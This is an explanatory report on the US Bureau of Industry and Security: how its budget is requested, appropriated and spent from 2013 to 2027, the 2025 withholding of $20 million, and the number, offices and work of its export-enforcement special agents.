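# The budget, appropriations and special agents of the US Bureau of Industry and Security

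## What the Bureau of Industry and Security does and how it is funded

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Department of Commerce agency that controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It also controls exports of certain firearms and some commercial satellite equipment. Its head is an under secretary of commerce, currently Jeffrey Kessler. Its budget for fiscal year 2026, which ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, was $235 million.

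An export control is a rule that bars a company from sending an item to a particular country or buyer, or for a particular use, either entirely or without a government licence. A company may need a licence to export a radar to an adversary but not to an ally. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how licensing works. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which screens the application against its watch lists. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each review it and recommend approval, denial or return without action. If they disagree, the case goes through a dispute process, and BIS records the final decision. BIS officials may also carry out an end-use check, before or after shipment, to verify that the foreign buyer is reliable and uses the item as the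 licence allows. BIS also maintains the Entity List, a register of foreign parties whose activities the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

Advanced chips brought this small bureau to wide attention. The processors that train and run artificial intelligence are commercial products, but the United States restricts their sale to China because they could help its military build AI-powered systems. BIS is responsible for enforcing that restriction. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) described the bureau as central to controls that some in Washington see as crucial to keeping the best AI chips from China. In 2025 BIS restricted exports of Nvidia's H20, which companies had previously shipped without a licence.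 In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers, more than ten times the bureau's annual budget, to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS agents co-led the investigation.

### The three units

BIS splits its budget among three units, and only two of them work mainly on exports.

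Export Administration writes the control rules and decides on licences. Its engineers and analysts judge what an item can do and whether it needs a licence, and they serve as technical witnesses in court cases. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the unit also investigates whether imports of a product, such as steel or semiconductors, threaten national security. The president may impose tariffs based on its findings. The unit surveys the defence industry, helps to review foreign investment and oversees chemical weapons treaty obligations.

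Export Enforcement investigates violations. Its budget pays for special agents in field offices around the country, analysts who look for suspicious buyers, a small office that enforces the law against joining foreign boycotts, and Export Control Officers, who work from embassies and consulates and carry out most end-use checks.

Management and Policy Coordination pays for the under secretary's office and its support staff. Since 2022 it has also included the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS), which deals with foreign technology coming into the United States. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the office was concentrating on one rule, which bars foreign adversaries' software from passenger cars starting in model year 2027 and their connected hardware starting in model year 2030. He expected the office's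 workload to stay steady, and the administration asked for no increase.

The table gives the division in fiscal year 2024, the base year for the administration's 2026 request.

| Unit | Positions | Full-time equivalents | Budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 218 | 216 | 74.2 |
| Export Enforcement | 247 | 240 | 86.0 |
| Management and Policy Coordination | 120 | 100 | 30.9 |
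| Total | 585 | 556 | 191.0 |

Growth in the total is therefore a poor measure of growth in export control. GAO traced 104 of the 182 positions that BIS added between 2013 and 2024 to OICTS. Enforcement has since grown. Kessler put it at $122 million and 299 positions in 2026, a little over half of the bureau's funding.

### Positions, full-time equivalents and special agents

People arguing about the bureau's size often confuse three counts: positions, full-time equivalents (FTEs) and special agents. A position is a funded job, whether or not anyone holds it. An FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. A special agent is a criminal investigator with law enforcement powers who works in Export Enforcement.

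Suppose Congress funds ten new jobs at BIS, eight for special agents and two for analysts. On 1 April, halfway through the fiscal year, BIS fills six of the agent jobs and one of the analyst jobs. The budget tables show ten more positions, but BIS has six more agents. By the end of the fiscal year, the seven new employees have each worked half a year, which counts as 3.5 full-time equivalents (FTE).

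For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for 226 more positions in Export Enforcement, 193 for special agents and 33 for other staff, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*. It expected the 226 positions to yield 176 full-time equivalents (FTE). At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the bureau's 585 positions were vacant. The enforcement unit then had 247 positions, and the 2026 submission put the number of criminal investigators at about 150.

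### From request to law

Each year BIS decides what funding it wants, and the president sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. A detailed justification for each agency accompanies the request and lists the increases sought and the jobs they would pay for. The justification is also meant to persuade. The submission for 2026 described its increase as the largest in the bureau's history, and the U.S. Government budget volume for 2027 used nearly the same words for a larger increase.

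Congress then holds hearings. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the House subcommittee that drafts the bureau's funding that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler appeared in July before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export control policy and can press for more money but does not write the spending bill.

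That bill is the annual Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) appropriations bill, one of twelve that fund the government. *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2026) reports that the 2026 act provided $82.6 billion, which covered the FBI, the federal prisons, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the whole Commerce Department. BIS received under 0.3 per cent of the total.

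The House and Senate appropriations committees each write a version of the spending bill. For 2026, the House committee released its bill on 14 July 2025 with $303 million for BIS, the full amount requested, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science Bill Text* (2025) followed three days later. Neither committee's figure is binding. Both chambers must agree on and pass a single text, which the president must then sign. The amount in the signed law is the enacted level.

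The agreement for that cycle came late. Negotiators released a compromise on 5 January 2026, the House passed it 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and the president signed it on 23 January. BIS received $235 million, $68 million less than the House committee had proposed.

The last step is a spending plan, in which the department sets out how it will use the money. The act specifies only a total for BIS, but it gives the accompanying explanatory statement force over how agencies allocate their funds. Section 505 of the act governs later shifts of money from one purpose to another, called reprogramming.

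### What a continuing resolution does to a growing agency

Congress rarely passes all its annual appropriations bills by 1 October, when the fiscal year begins. To avoid a funding gap, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running, normally at the previous year's level. If it passes neither, most of the affected work has to stop. Fiscal 2026 opened with a 42-day gap, from 1 October to 11 November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and BIS reported that the shutdown slowed its licence reviews.

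Fiscal 2027 began under a continuing resolution. President Trump signed it on 2 September 2026, as Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) notes, and it expires on 11 December. In the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026), section 101 provides money at the 2026 rate, and section 104 forbids any project or activity that had no funding in 2026. Section 110 requires agencies to take only "the most limited funding action" that the act permits because, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary*, Congress has not yet made its final funding decisions. Section 112 lets an agency draw money faster to avoid sending staff home unpaid, once it has cut or deferred other administrative costs.

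For BIS, the funding rate matters more than the ban on new activities. The bureau already investigates illegal exports, so section 104 would not by itself prevent it from hiring another agent. But at $235 million a year, BIS would receive about $46 million for the 72 days to 11 December, compared with about $89 million at the $450 million that the president has requested for 2027. BIS cannot spend the difference merely because the president has requested it, and it would be imprudent to hire many permanent staff before knowing which annual total will apply.

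Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, for programmes with urgent needs. The current resolution includes anomalies for the 2030 census, a weather satellite programme, the FBI and the US Marshals Service. Its provisions for Commerce and Justice accounts include none for BIS.

Another stopgap looks likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that the White House has suggested an extension to 31 March and that some Democrats prefer February. An extension to 31 March would keep BIS at its 2026 rate for the first half of fiscal 2027, leaving six months to use any increase.

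### The wording of the appropriation

All of this money reaches BIS through one account, "Operations and Administration", which is funded by one long paragraph of the CJS act. The 2026 submission reprints the paragraph with the old figures in square brackets and the proposed ones beside them.

The bureau's paragraph in the appropriations act funds the "necessary expenses for export administration and national security activities" of the Commerce Department. It also allows BIS to pay for the medical care of families posted overseas, hire people abroad by contract, reward informers, buy cars and spend up to $13,500 on official entertainment abroad. The statute lists these because federal agencies need specific authority for several of them. Another clause lets the bureau keep payments for materials and services that it provides, but nothing in the paragraph lets it keep the penalties it imposes.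 BIS depends on the appropriation, unlike the Patent and Trademark Office, whose fees are set to cover its whole cost under the same act.

The administration proposed to raise the appropriation from $191 million to $303 million, and the part that would "remain available until expended" from $76 million to $122 million. An appropriation normally lapses at the end of its fiscal year unless the law expressly provides otherwise, as this phrase does. The part that does not lapse has stayed at about 40 per cent of the total. It was $94 million of the $235 million in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), the bill that became the 2026 law. It is $180 million of the $450 million in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027*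 (2026), which the House committee sent to the floor in May.

Carried-over money reduces the effect of a late budget, and it allows a year's spending to differ from the appropriation. In fiscal 2024 BIS received $191 million and committed $200.3 million, largely because it had carried over $10.3 million into the year. About $0.9 million expired unused.

The old paragraph also labelled $20 million of the $191 million an emergency requirement. BIS could use this money like the rest, but emergency money does not count against the ceilings that Congress sets on ordinary annual spending. The administration proposed to drop the label for 2026, and the enacted law does not include it. The emergency label probably explains why Export Compliance Daily reported the same proposed increase as both $112 million and $132 million. The first is the increase over the full $191 million, and the second is the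 increase over the $171 million that excludes the emergency money.

Budget officials sort federal spending by function, and the budget tables class part of the BIS account as "defense-related activities" (function 054), a label that does not appear in the appropriation paragraph. The money stays with BIS, but the label matters because the appropriations committees work within separate defence and non-defence totals. For 2026, the House committee had $6.2 billion for defence and $70.6 billion for everything else in the CJS bill, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2025).

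In fiscal 2024 the defence-related share of the BIS account was $117.4 million, or 61 per cent. The 2026 request would have raised it by $121.8 million, to $239.2 million, or 79 per cent. The total request rose by only $112 million, so defence-related money would have accounted for the whole increase, and non-defence money would have fallen by almost $10 million. These shares are usable only for the bureau as a whole, because the 2026 tables list $39.7 million as the defence-related part of Management and Policy Coordination, a unit whose entire budget is $30.9 million, and the bureau does not reconcile the two figures.

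## Funding from 2013 to 2025 and the Biden administration's requests

BIS's annual appropriation roughly doubled, from about $94 million in fiscal 2013 to $191 million in fiscal 2024. Most of the growth came in 2022 and 2023, and almost half of the money added in those two years went to an office that does not work on exports. Congress then kept the appropriation at $191 million for two more years, and in March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million of it.

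GAO starts its history of the bureau's funding in 2013. The table shows that year alongside 2020 to 2025. The request columns cover the four budgets that President Biden sent to Congress.

| Fiscal year | Request ($ million) | Enacted level ($ million) | Positions requested | Positions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | about 94 | – | 403 |
| 2020 | – | 127.7 | – | 369 |
| 2021 | – | 133.0 | – | 394 |
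| 2022 | 142.4 | 141.0, plus 22.1 for Ukraine | 455 | 392 |
| 2023 | 199.5 | 191.0 | 593 | 585 |
| 2024 | 222.4 | 191.0 | 587 | 585 |
| 2025 | 223.4 | 191.0, of which 20.0 withheld | 611 | – |

BIS has counted positions for the same year in different ways, so comparisons around 2022 need care. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2022 President's Budget Submission* (2021) listed 448 positions for 2021, but its *Fiscal Year 2023 President's Budget Request* (2022) gave 394 as the actual figure for that year. The apparent jump from 392 positions to 585 in 2023 therefore exaggerates how many Congress added. BIS had asked for 145 new positions that year, starting from 448.

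Over the whole period, appropriations grew by $97 million, or 104 per cent, according to GAO. After adjusting for consumer prices, the growth was $66 million, or 52 per cent. About $58 million of the $97 million, or 60 per cent, came in 2022 and 2023. The 2013 figure reflects an $8.2 million rescission, a cancellation of money Congress had already provided, which makes the growth look somewhat larger than it was. Adding that money back would reduce the nominal growth to a little under 90 per cent.

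The BIS budget grew over these years, even in real terms. Alan Estevez, who led the bureau under President Biden, nevertheless told a congressional panel that it was keeping pace despite a doubled caseload and a budget that had been flat for ten years, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *Eztevez Asks Hill for Funds to Meet Workload*. His description of the budget is more accurate for the staff who write the rules and decide on licences.

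### What the new money bought

Comparing 2021 with 2024, unit by unit, shows where the $58 million went.

| Unit | 2021 ($ million) | 2024 ($ million) | Increase ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 59.8 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| Export Enforcement | 69.0 | 86.0 | 17.0 |
| Management and Policy Coordination | 4.2 | 30.9 | 26.6 |
| Total | 133.0 | 191.0 | 58.0 |

Export Administration and Export Enforcement each grew by about a quarter in three years, before adjusting for inflation. Management and Policy Coordination grew sevenfold because it houses OICTS, which reviews technology supply chains, a job Congress gave BIS in 2022. According to the statement accompanying the 2022 act, the bureau's $141 million was meant to cover this work, although the annual appropriation had risen by only $8 million. Proper funding came in 2023. BIS officials told GAO that the bureau used $26 million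 of that year's $50 million increase to set up and run the office.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received money for staff well before it hired them. In fiscal 2023, Management and Policy Coordination had 120 positions but used only 21 full-time equivalents of work, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request*. Slow hiring probably explains much of the $10.3 million that BIS carried into 2024. At the end of that year, 17 per cent of positions in the supply chain office (18 of 104) were still vacant, compared with 8 per cent in Export Enforcement and 6 per cent in Export Administration.

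The other large addition came from the Ukraine Supplemental Appropriations Act, which became law in March 2022, the month after Russia's invasion. It gave BIS $22.1 million, available until 30 September 2024, to carry out and enforce the new controls on Russia. Congress barred BIS from using the money to increase its number of permanent positions but let it appoint temporary staff without following the usual civil service procedures. BIS created 57 temporary jobs.

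BIS later moved 56 of the 57 into permanent positions that were already vacant, 26 in Export Enforcement and 30 in Export Administration, and paid for the conversions from its 2023 and 2024 appropriations. The supplement let BIS recruit quickly, but the annual budget then had to cover the salaries just as it stopped growing.

The $22 million emergency supplement brought the bureau's funding for 2022 to $163.1 million, so the $191 million for 2023 was an increase of about $28 million. The supplement was not in addition to the $58 million. The annual appropriation rose by $50 million in 2023, of which $26 million went to the supply chain office. The $24 million left for everything else was only slightly more than the supplement, which was running out. BIS had until late 2024 to spend the supplement, so the change was spread out.

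Staffing followed a similar pattern. Outside the supply chain office, almost all the growth since 2013 was in Export Enforcement, which grew 44 per cent, from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration went from 217 to 218.

Export Administration fell to 167 positions in 2020, the year BIS took over export controls on certain firearms from the State Department, and had 180 in 2022. Later growth returned it to its 2013 level. Meanwhile, the number of licence applications that BIS processed rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023.

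### What the Biden administration asked for

Each request included one increase to cover the rising cost of existing work, such as pay and rents, and another to pay for new or larger programmes. The table separates the two, using the base year from which BIS calculated each request. The enforcement column shows only programme changes, net of proposed cuts.

| Fiscal year | Total increase sought ($ million) | Cost of existing work ($ million) | Programme changes ($ million) | Enforcement share of programme changes |
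|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 1.3 | $0.6 million, 4 positions |
| 2023 | 66.5 | 13.6 | 52.9 | $9.2 million, 24 positions |
| 2024 | 31.4 | 16.9 | 14.6 | $3.0 million, 2 positions |
| 2025 | 32.4 | 18.2 | 14.2 | $7.1 million, 7 positions |

In four years, then, the administration proposed 37 new positions in Export Enforcement. The Trump administration proposed 226 in its request for 2026 alone.

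The request for 2022 proposed little change. Its main new item was $2.1 million and seven positions, four of them in enforcement, to review technology supply chains. BIS also proposed to take $841,000 from the Export Control Officer programme. Congress provided $141.0 million, $1.4 million less than the request, and added the Ukraine money in the same act.

The 2023 request was far more ambitious, but export enforcement was a small part of it. The supply chain office accounted for $36.2 million and 114 of the 145 new positions. For enforcement, BIS requested $7.3 million and 20 positions under the heading "Securing the U.S. Technology Ecosystem", and $1.9 million and four positions for work with close allies. These positions were to include special agents and analysts. The request, drawn up before Congress had settled the 2022 budget, again proposed the $841,000 cut to the overseas officers.

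The U.S. Government budget volume for 2023 presented the increase as $36 million for the supply chain work and another $30 million for BIS. Almost half of the $30 million would have covered the rising cost of existing work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calculated at the time that nearly 90 per cent of the increase would go to inflation and to missions unrelated to export controls, according to a news report in Communications Today. The share is lower in the bureau's own tables, at 75 per cent for inflation and the supply chain office combined, or 81 per cent if surveys of the defence industry are included. Still, CSIS was right that a $66 million increase would have done little for export controls. It recommended adding $44.6 million a year.

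The 2023 request was the only Biden request that Congress largely granted. BIS received $191.0 million, $8.5 million less than it had requested. The entire reduction came from Management and Policy Coordination, which received $30.9 million instead of $40.9 million. Export Enforcement received all 247 positions requested and $85.8 million, about half a million dollars more than BIS had sought. Export Administration also received slightly more than requested.

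The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2024 President's Budget Request* (2023) sought $222.4 million but only four new positions. Two of these were in Export Enforcement, both for a project to manage and share data. The largest programme increase, $8.5 million, was again for the supply chain office. The defence-related part of the budget was to rise by $43.1 million, but $36.2 million of that came from reclassifying Management and Policy Coordination as defence-related, which added nothing to enforcement.

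For 2025 the administration requested $223.4 million, slightly more than it had the year before. BIS estimated that existing work would cost an extra $18.2 million and proposed cuts of the same amount. Of these cuts, $9.0 million would have come from secure facilities and contracts planned for the supply chain office. Another $5.3 million would have come from computing and telecommunications contracts, although BIS also requested $3.5 million to modernise its systems. The remaining $3.9 million would have come from defence industry surveys, the same amount BIS had asked Congress to add for them in 2023.

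The administration's main enforcement request for 2025 was $8.0 million and six positions to keep Export Control Officers in Finland and Taiwan and to add posts in Central and South America. Two years earlier, it had proposed trimming the overseas programme. It also requested $8.9 million and ten positions, seven of them in the supply chain office, to implement President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence. Under the order, American cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models with potential for cyberattacks, and the office would assess the reports.

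The Biden administration relied heavily on export controls but asked for few enforcement staff. BIS officials told GAO that statutory spending limits, such as those in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, often led the bureau to cut its requests substantially. The act's limits could plausibly explain the 2025 request, but they cannot explain why the administration requested only two positions for 2024, because it published that budget in March 2023 and the act passed in June. GAO also found no documented analysis behind the number of positions BIS requested each year, so the requests are weak evidence of how many people it needed.

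### How Congress arrived at $191 million three times

The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2024* shows that BIS received the same appropriation in 2024 as in 2023. The act cut the Commerce Department's funding by 2.1 per cent, while total CJS funding fell by 1.4 per cent, according to James (2024) in *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. An earlier House version would have cut the department's funding by 13 per cent.

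Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned senators that returning BIS to its 2022 funding would mean 125 fewer positions, which she called "crushing", Communications Today reported. Congress avoided this partly by labeling $20 million of the $191 million as emergency funding, which kept it outside the new spending limits.

For 2025, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $186.7 million for BIS, according to its *FY25 CJS Full Committee Bill Summary*. This was $4.3 million, or 2 per cent, below the 2024 level and $36.7 million below the request. The bill would have cut the Commerce Department's funding by 9 per cent.

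The bill never became law. Congress had enacted none of the twelve regular appropriations acts when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2024, and it passed a continuing resolution that ran to 20 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025*. After another stopgap, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution in March 2025 instead of regular bills. It funded most CJS accounts at their 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). BIS again received $191 million, including the $20 million designated as emergency funding.

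### What the freeze cost

A constant appropriation buys less each year, but the size of the loss depends on what one counts.

If costs rose by 3 per cent a year, close to the rise in consumer prices at the time, $191 million in 2025 would have bought what $180 million bought in 2023. Inflation alone would have cut BIS's purchasing power by $11 million, or about 6 per cent, over those two years.

Pay rises account for much of this. The bureau budgeted for increases in federal civilian pay of 5.2 per cent in January 2024 and 2.0 per cent in January 2025. Pay and benefits took 65 per cent of the appropriation in 2021, and the same share of the $191 million would be about $125 million. On that basis, the 2024 rise, in force for all of fiscal 2025, and the 2025 rise, in force for nine months of it, would have cost roughly $8 million that year. This overlaps with the $11 million, so the two should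 not be added.

BIS's own figures were larger. It calculated that continuing its 2023 work would cost $207.9 million in 2024, $16.9 million more than it received. For 2025 it put the cost of existing work at $209.2 million, $18.2 million more than the appropriation. These figures appear in the budget documents as "inflationary adjustments", but they include much besides inflation.

Pay rises made up only $3.0 million of the $18.2 million in adjustments for 2025. Half of the total, $9.1 million, was an increase in BIS's payments to the Commerce Department's Working Capital Fund, which finances services shared across the department. Another $5.4 million covered a full year of employment in jobs that BIS had previously funded for only part of a year, as the bureau filled its new positions. Both years' adjustments allowed for 29 more full-time equivalents.

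A reasonable estimate is therefore that rising prices had eroded BIS's funding by $11 million by 2025. The estimate rises to as much as $18 million with the bureau's higher overheads and the cost of filling jobs that Congress had already approved. Neither figure includes the $20 million that BIS then lost.

### The $20 million withheld in 2025

Under section 1110 of the full-year resolution, BIS could spend its $20 million in emergency money only if the president, as well as Congress, designated it as an emergency requirement.

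On 24 March 2025 President Trump designated 16 emergency appropriations and refused to designate another 11, worth nearly $3 billion. The White House's *Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement* (2025) lists the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals Service and NASA among the approved accounts, but not BIS, which is funded by the same bill. Trump said Congress had improperly labelled the 11 items as emergencies under a June 2023 "side deal with the Democrats" to evade the spending caps. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, had advised the president that none of the money, including the part he recommended releasing, was truly for emergencies.

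BIS lost the money because of how Congress had classified it. Nothing in the documents suggests that the administration considered the bureau overfunded, and less than two months later the same administration proposed the largest increase in the bureau's history.

The refusal left BIS with $171 million for 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could See 10.5% Funding Cut in FY 2025, Senator Says* (2025) reports that Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, gave that figure the next day. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), six Democratic senators put the cut at 12 per cent. Both percentages describe the same $20 million cut, which is just under 12 per cent of the remaining $171 million and 10.5 per cent of the original $191 million. Cuts are usually expressed as a share of the original amount, so 10.5 per cent is the standard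 figure.

In practice BIS had less room in its budget than that, because the cut came almost six months into the fiscal year. If it had been spending at an even rate until then, $20 million was about a fifth of what it had left. It also couldn't rely on savings from earlier years, as it had in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* shows that it ended 2024 with only $1.1 million to carry forward. Added to the $171 million, that gave BIS about $172 million for 2025, some 14 per cent less than it had committed the year before and $37 million less than the $209.2 million it had estimated for its existing work.

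The six senators asked Vought whether the administration intended to shrink the bureau's workforce, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Senators Criticize Administration's BIS Funding Cut* (2025). They pointed out that the government had added dozens of names to the Entity List in the same week. They also argued that the cut was illegal, because the law required the president to designate all of the emergency money or none.

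Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, joined Murray in challenging the decision in a letter of 27 March (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, added that nearly every appropriations act under spending caps had contained the same provision for more than twenty years, and that Vought had applied it as an all-or-nothing rule during President Trump's first term.

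The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* described these protests as a "bipartisan outcry" over "proposed cuts" to BIS. The article was published on 2 April 2025, so "proposed cuts" refers to the withheld $20 million, not to the requests for 2026 and 2027, which both sought large increases. "Bipartisan" needs some qualification, because Collins was the only Republican critic the newsletter named, and the passages it quoted from the letter to Vought defended Congress's control over spending without mentioning export controls. The warnings about national security came from Democrats and from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wrote to Vought on 31 March.

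The March cut explains why Export Compliance Daily gave two figures for the increase proposed for 2026, $112 million (59 per cent) and $132 million (77 per cent). The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272* used only the smaller figure because the enacted level was still $191 million.

Both calculations are correct. The enacted level is the better baseline for judging what Congress decided, while $171 million is better for judging how much more BIS could spend. The choice of baseline also matters for the final 2026 appropriation of $235 million, which was 23 per cent above the enacted level for 2025 but 37 per cent above the $171 million that the White House had let BIS use.

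## How many special agents there are and how long it takes to add more

BIS had about 150 special agents in mid-2025, according to the most recent official count. Congress has since paid for 52 more jobs in Export Enforcement. Most of them are probably for agents, which would bring the total to somewhat under 200 once BIS has filled them. A recruit who has never been a federal investigator needs a top secret clearance and about three months at an academy, and may not start on cases until more than a year after Congress provides the money.

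### The number of agents since 2013

BIS regularly publishes the number of positions in Export Enforcement, but it seldom says how many of them belong to agents.

| Date | Export Enforcement positions | Full-time equivalents | Special agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2013 | 171 | – | – |
| Fiscal 2023 | 247 | 203 | about 140 (inferred) |
| Fiscal 2024 | 247 | 240 | – |
| Mid-2025 | – | – | about 150 |
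| Fiscal 2026 | 299 | – | – |

The position counts for 2013 and 2024 come from GAO, and those for 2026 come from Kessler. The other position counts and the full-time equivalents come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the figure of 150 in its 2026 submission, as part of an argument about engineers. It wrote that 33 technical staff supported "approximately 150" criminal investigators, the civil service title for special agents. The number is round and may or may not include supervisors, headquarters staff and agents posted abroad.

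The earlier figure is based on a remark by Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary at BIS under President Biden. According to WTTL's trade newsletter report *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*, she told a House panel that the Ukraine supplement had paid for 14 new special agents, whom BIS had since moved into its regular budget. She also said that a return to 2022 funding would cut 10 per cent of BIS's agents. If the 14 agents were the 10 per cent, BIS had about 140 agents in 2023 and about 126 before the supplement. Since the 10 per cent may be rounded, the 2023 total could have been anywhere from 133 to 147, so the number of agents may hardly have changed over the next two years.

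No comparable figure exists for 2013. If agents made up about three in five Export Enforcement staff then, as they did in mid-2025, there would have been a little over 100 of them. This is only a rough estimate, because BIS may have changed the mix of agents and analysts between those dates.

The 2024 figure of 240 full-time equivalents also needs caution, because it is probably a plan that BIS never updated. BIS printed it in March 2024, halfway through the fiscal year, and repeated it in the next submission even though the unit had by then committed $2.8 million less than planned. About 20 of the unit's 247 positions were vacant when the year ended, which leaves roughly 227 people. The 2023 figure of 203 is a recorded one, 44 below the number of positions.

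Published figures also disagree because writers use "agent", "officer" and "enforcement staff" loosely. People who are not agents hold around two in five Export Enforcement jobs. One enforcement job advertised on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, involves researching suspicious companies, recommending investigative leads and assisting special agents. Calling all 299 positions "agents" would overstate the number of agents by at least half.

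The number of agents in 2026 can only be estimated. The administration asked for 226 new enforcement positions, 193 of them (85 per cent) for agents, and Congress funded 52. If BIS kept the same mix, about 44 of the 52 are for agents, which would bring the force to about 194. If all 52 went to agents, the force would grow to about 202. Filling jobs that were already vacant in 2025 could add a few more. These are totals for a fully staffed unit, and BIS will have had fewer agents for most of 2026.

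### Where the agents work

In mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had agents in 30 places in the United States. In its 2026 submission, BIS listed nine field offices, in or near Washington, New York, Boston, Miami, Chicago, Dallas, Phoenix, San Jose and Los Angeles. It also has three smaller resident offices in Atlanta, Houston and Portland.

In the other 18 cities, BIS agents work in another agency's office. Fourteen of these offices belong to the FBI, including those in Seattle, Minneapolis and Tampa. Agents in Denver and San Antonio work in offices of the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates crimes affecting the military, and those in Baltimore and Detroit work in offices of Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the Department of Homeland Security.

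The network of offices has grown faster than the number of agents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its enforcement office was in 20 cities on *Export Administration*, a web page archived in December 2020. BIS opened its ninth field office in June 2022, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Industry and Security's Law Enforcement Oversight Policies and Procedures* (2023). A special agent in charge runs each field office with an assistant, and agents who work at borrowed desks belong to the nearest field office.

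Gregory Dunlap, who used to run the Los Angeles office, said that most field offices had about 10 to 12 agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). Nine offices of that size would have 90 to 108 agents. That would leave 42 to 60 of the 150 agents for the resident offices, the 18 borrowed desks, headquarters and any posts abroad that BIS includes in the total, so many of the borrowed desks probably have one or two agents each. When one of those agents resigns or goes abroad for a few weeks, BIS may have nobody left in the city.

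BIS can cover more of the country without renting offices by placing agents at borrowed desks, where they work next to investigators who have more staff and equipment. This arrangement also makes the bureau's contribution harder to measure, since several agencies may work on the same case.

### What an agent does in an investigation

A special agent carries a gun and can make arrests and run undercover operations, but much of the work is paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's June 2026 vacancy notice, *Criminal Investigator Job in Salt Lake City, UT*, lists the main duties.

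Suppose a bank reports odd payments by a small electronics dealer, and a BIS analyst notices that the dealer has begun shipping AI servers to a new company in Southeast Asia. The analyst passes the lead to a field office. An agent there checks the dealer's export filings, decides how far to take the inquiry and asks an engineer in Export Administration whether the servers needed a licence. If another shipment is about to leave, the agent can detain it. An Export Control Officer may visit the supposed buyer to see whether the earlier servers are there.

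The agent then has to show who knew what. That can involve subpoenas for bank and shipping records, interviews with employees, surveillance, informants and a search warrant for the dealer's premises. The agent works with a federal prosecutor on criminal charges, and with the Commerce Department's lawyers on a civil fine or a ban on exporting. Agents also give talks to companies about suspicious orders, partly because exporters are a good source of leads.

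Many inquiries never reach court. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*, its investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies that year. The bureau also completed 53 administrative cases, issued 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232.

Chip exports are only part of the agents' work. The convictions from October and November 2024 include cases about aircraft parts for Venezuela, toxins for China, guns for Mexico and a ring that exported stolen vehicles. Dividing the value of chip exports by 150 agents would therefore assume that more agents work on chips than actually do.

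### Officials posted abroad

BIS had 12 Export Control Officers abroad in June 2025. A year later Kessler told Congress that BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and wanted 65. The two counts probably cover much the same kind of job, but they may not be directly comparable.

| Date | Number | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 9 locations, plus Canada | Export Control Officers, plus one analyst |
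| September 2024 | about 11 | Export Control Officers |
| June 2025 | 12, in ten cities | "officers overseas" |
| July 2025 | 11 | Export Control Officers |
| Fiscal 2026 | 25 | "enforcement officials stationed overseas" |
| Fiscal 2027 request | 65 | "enforcement officials stationed overseas" |

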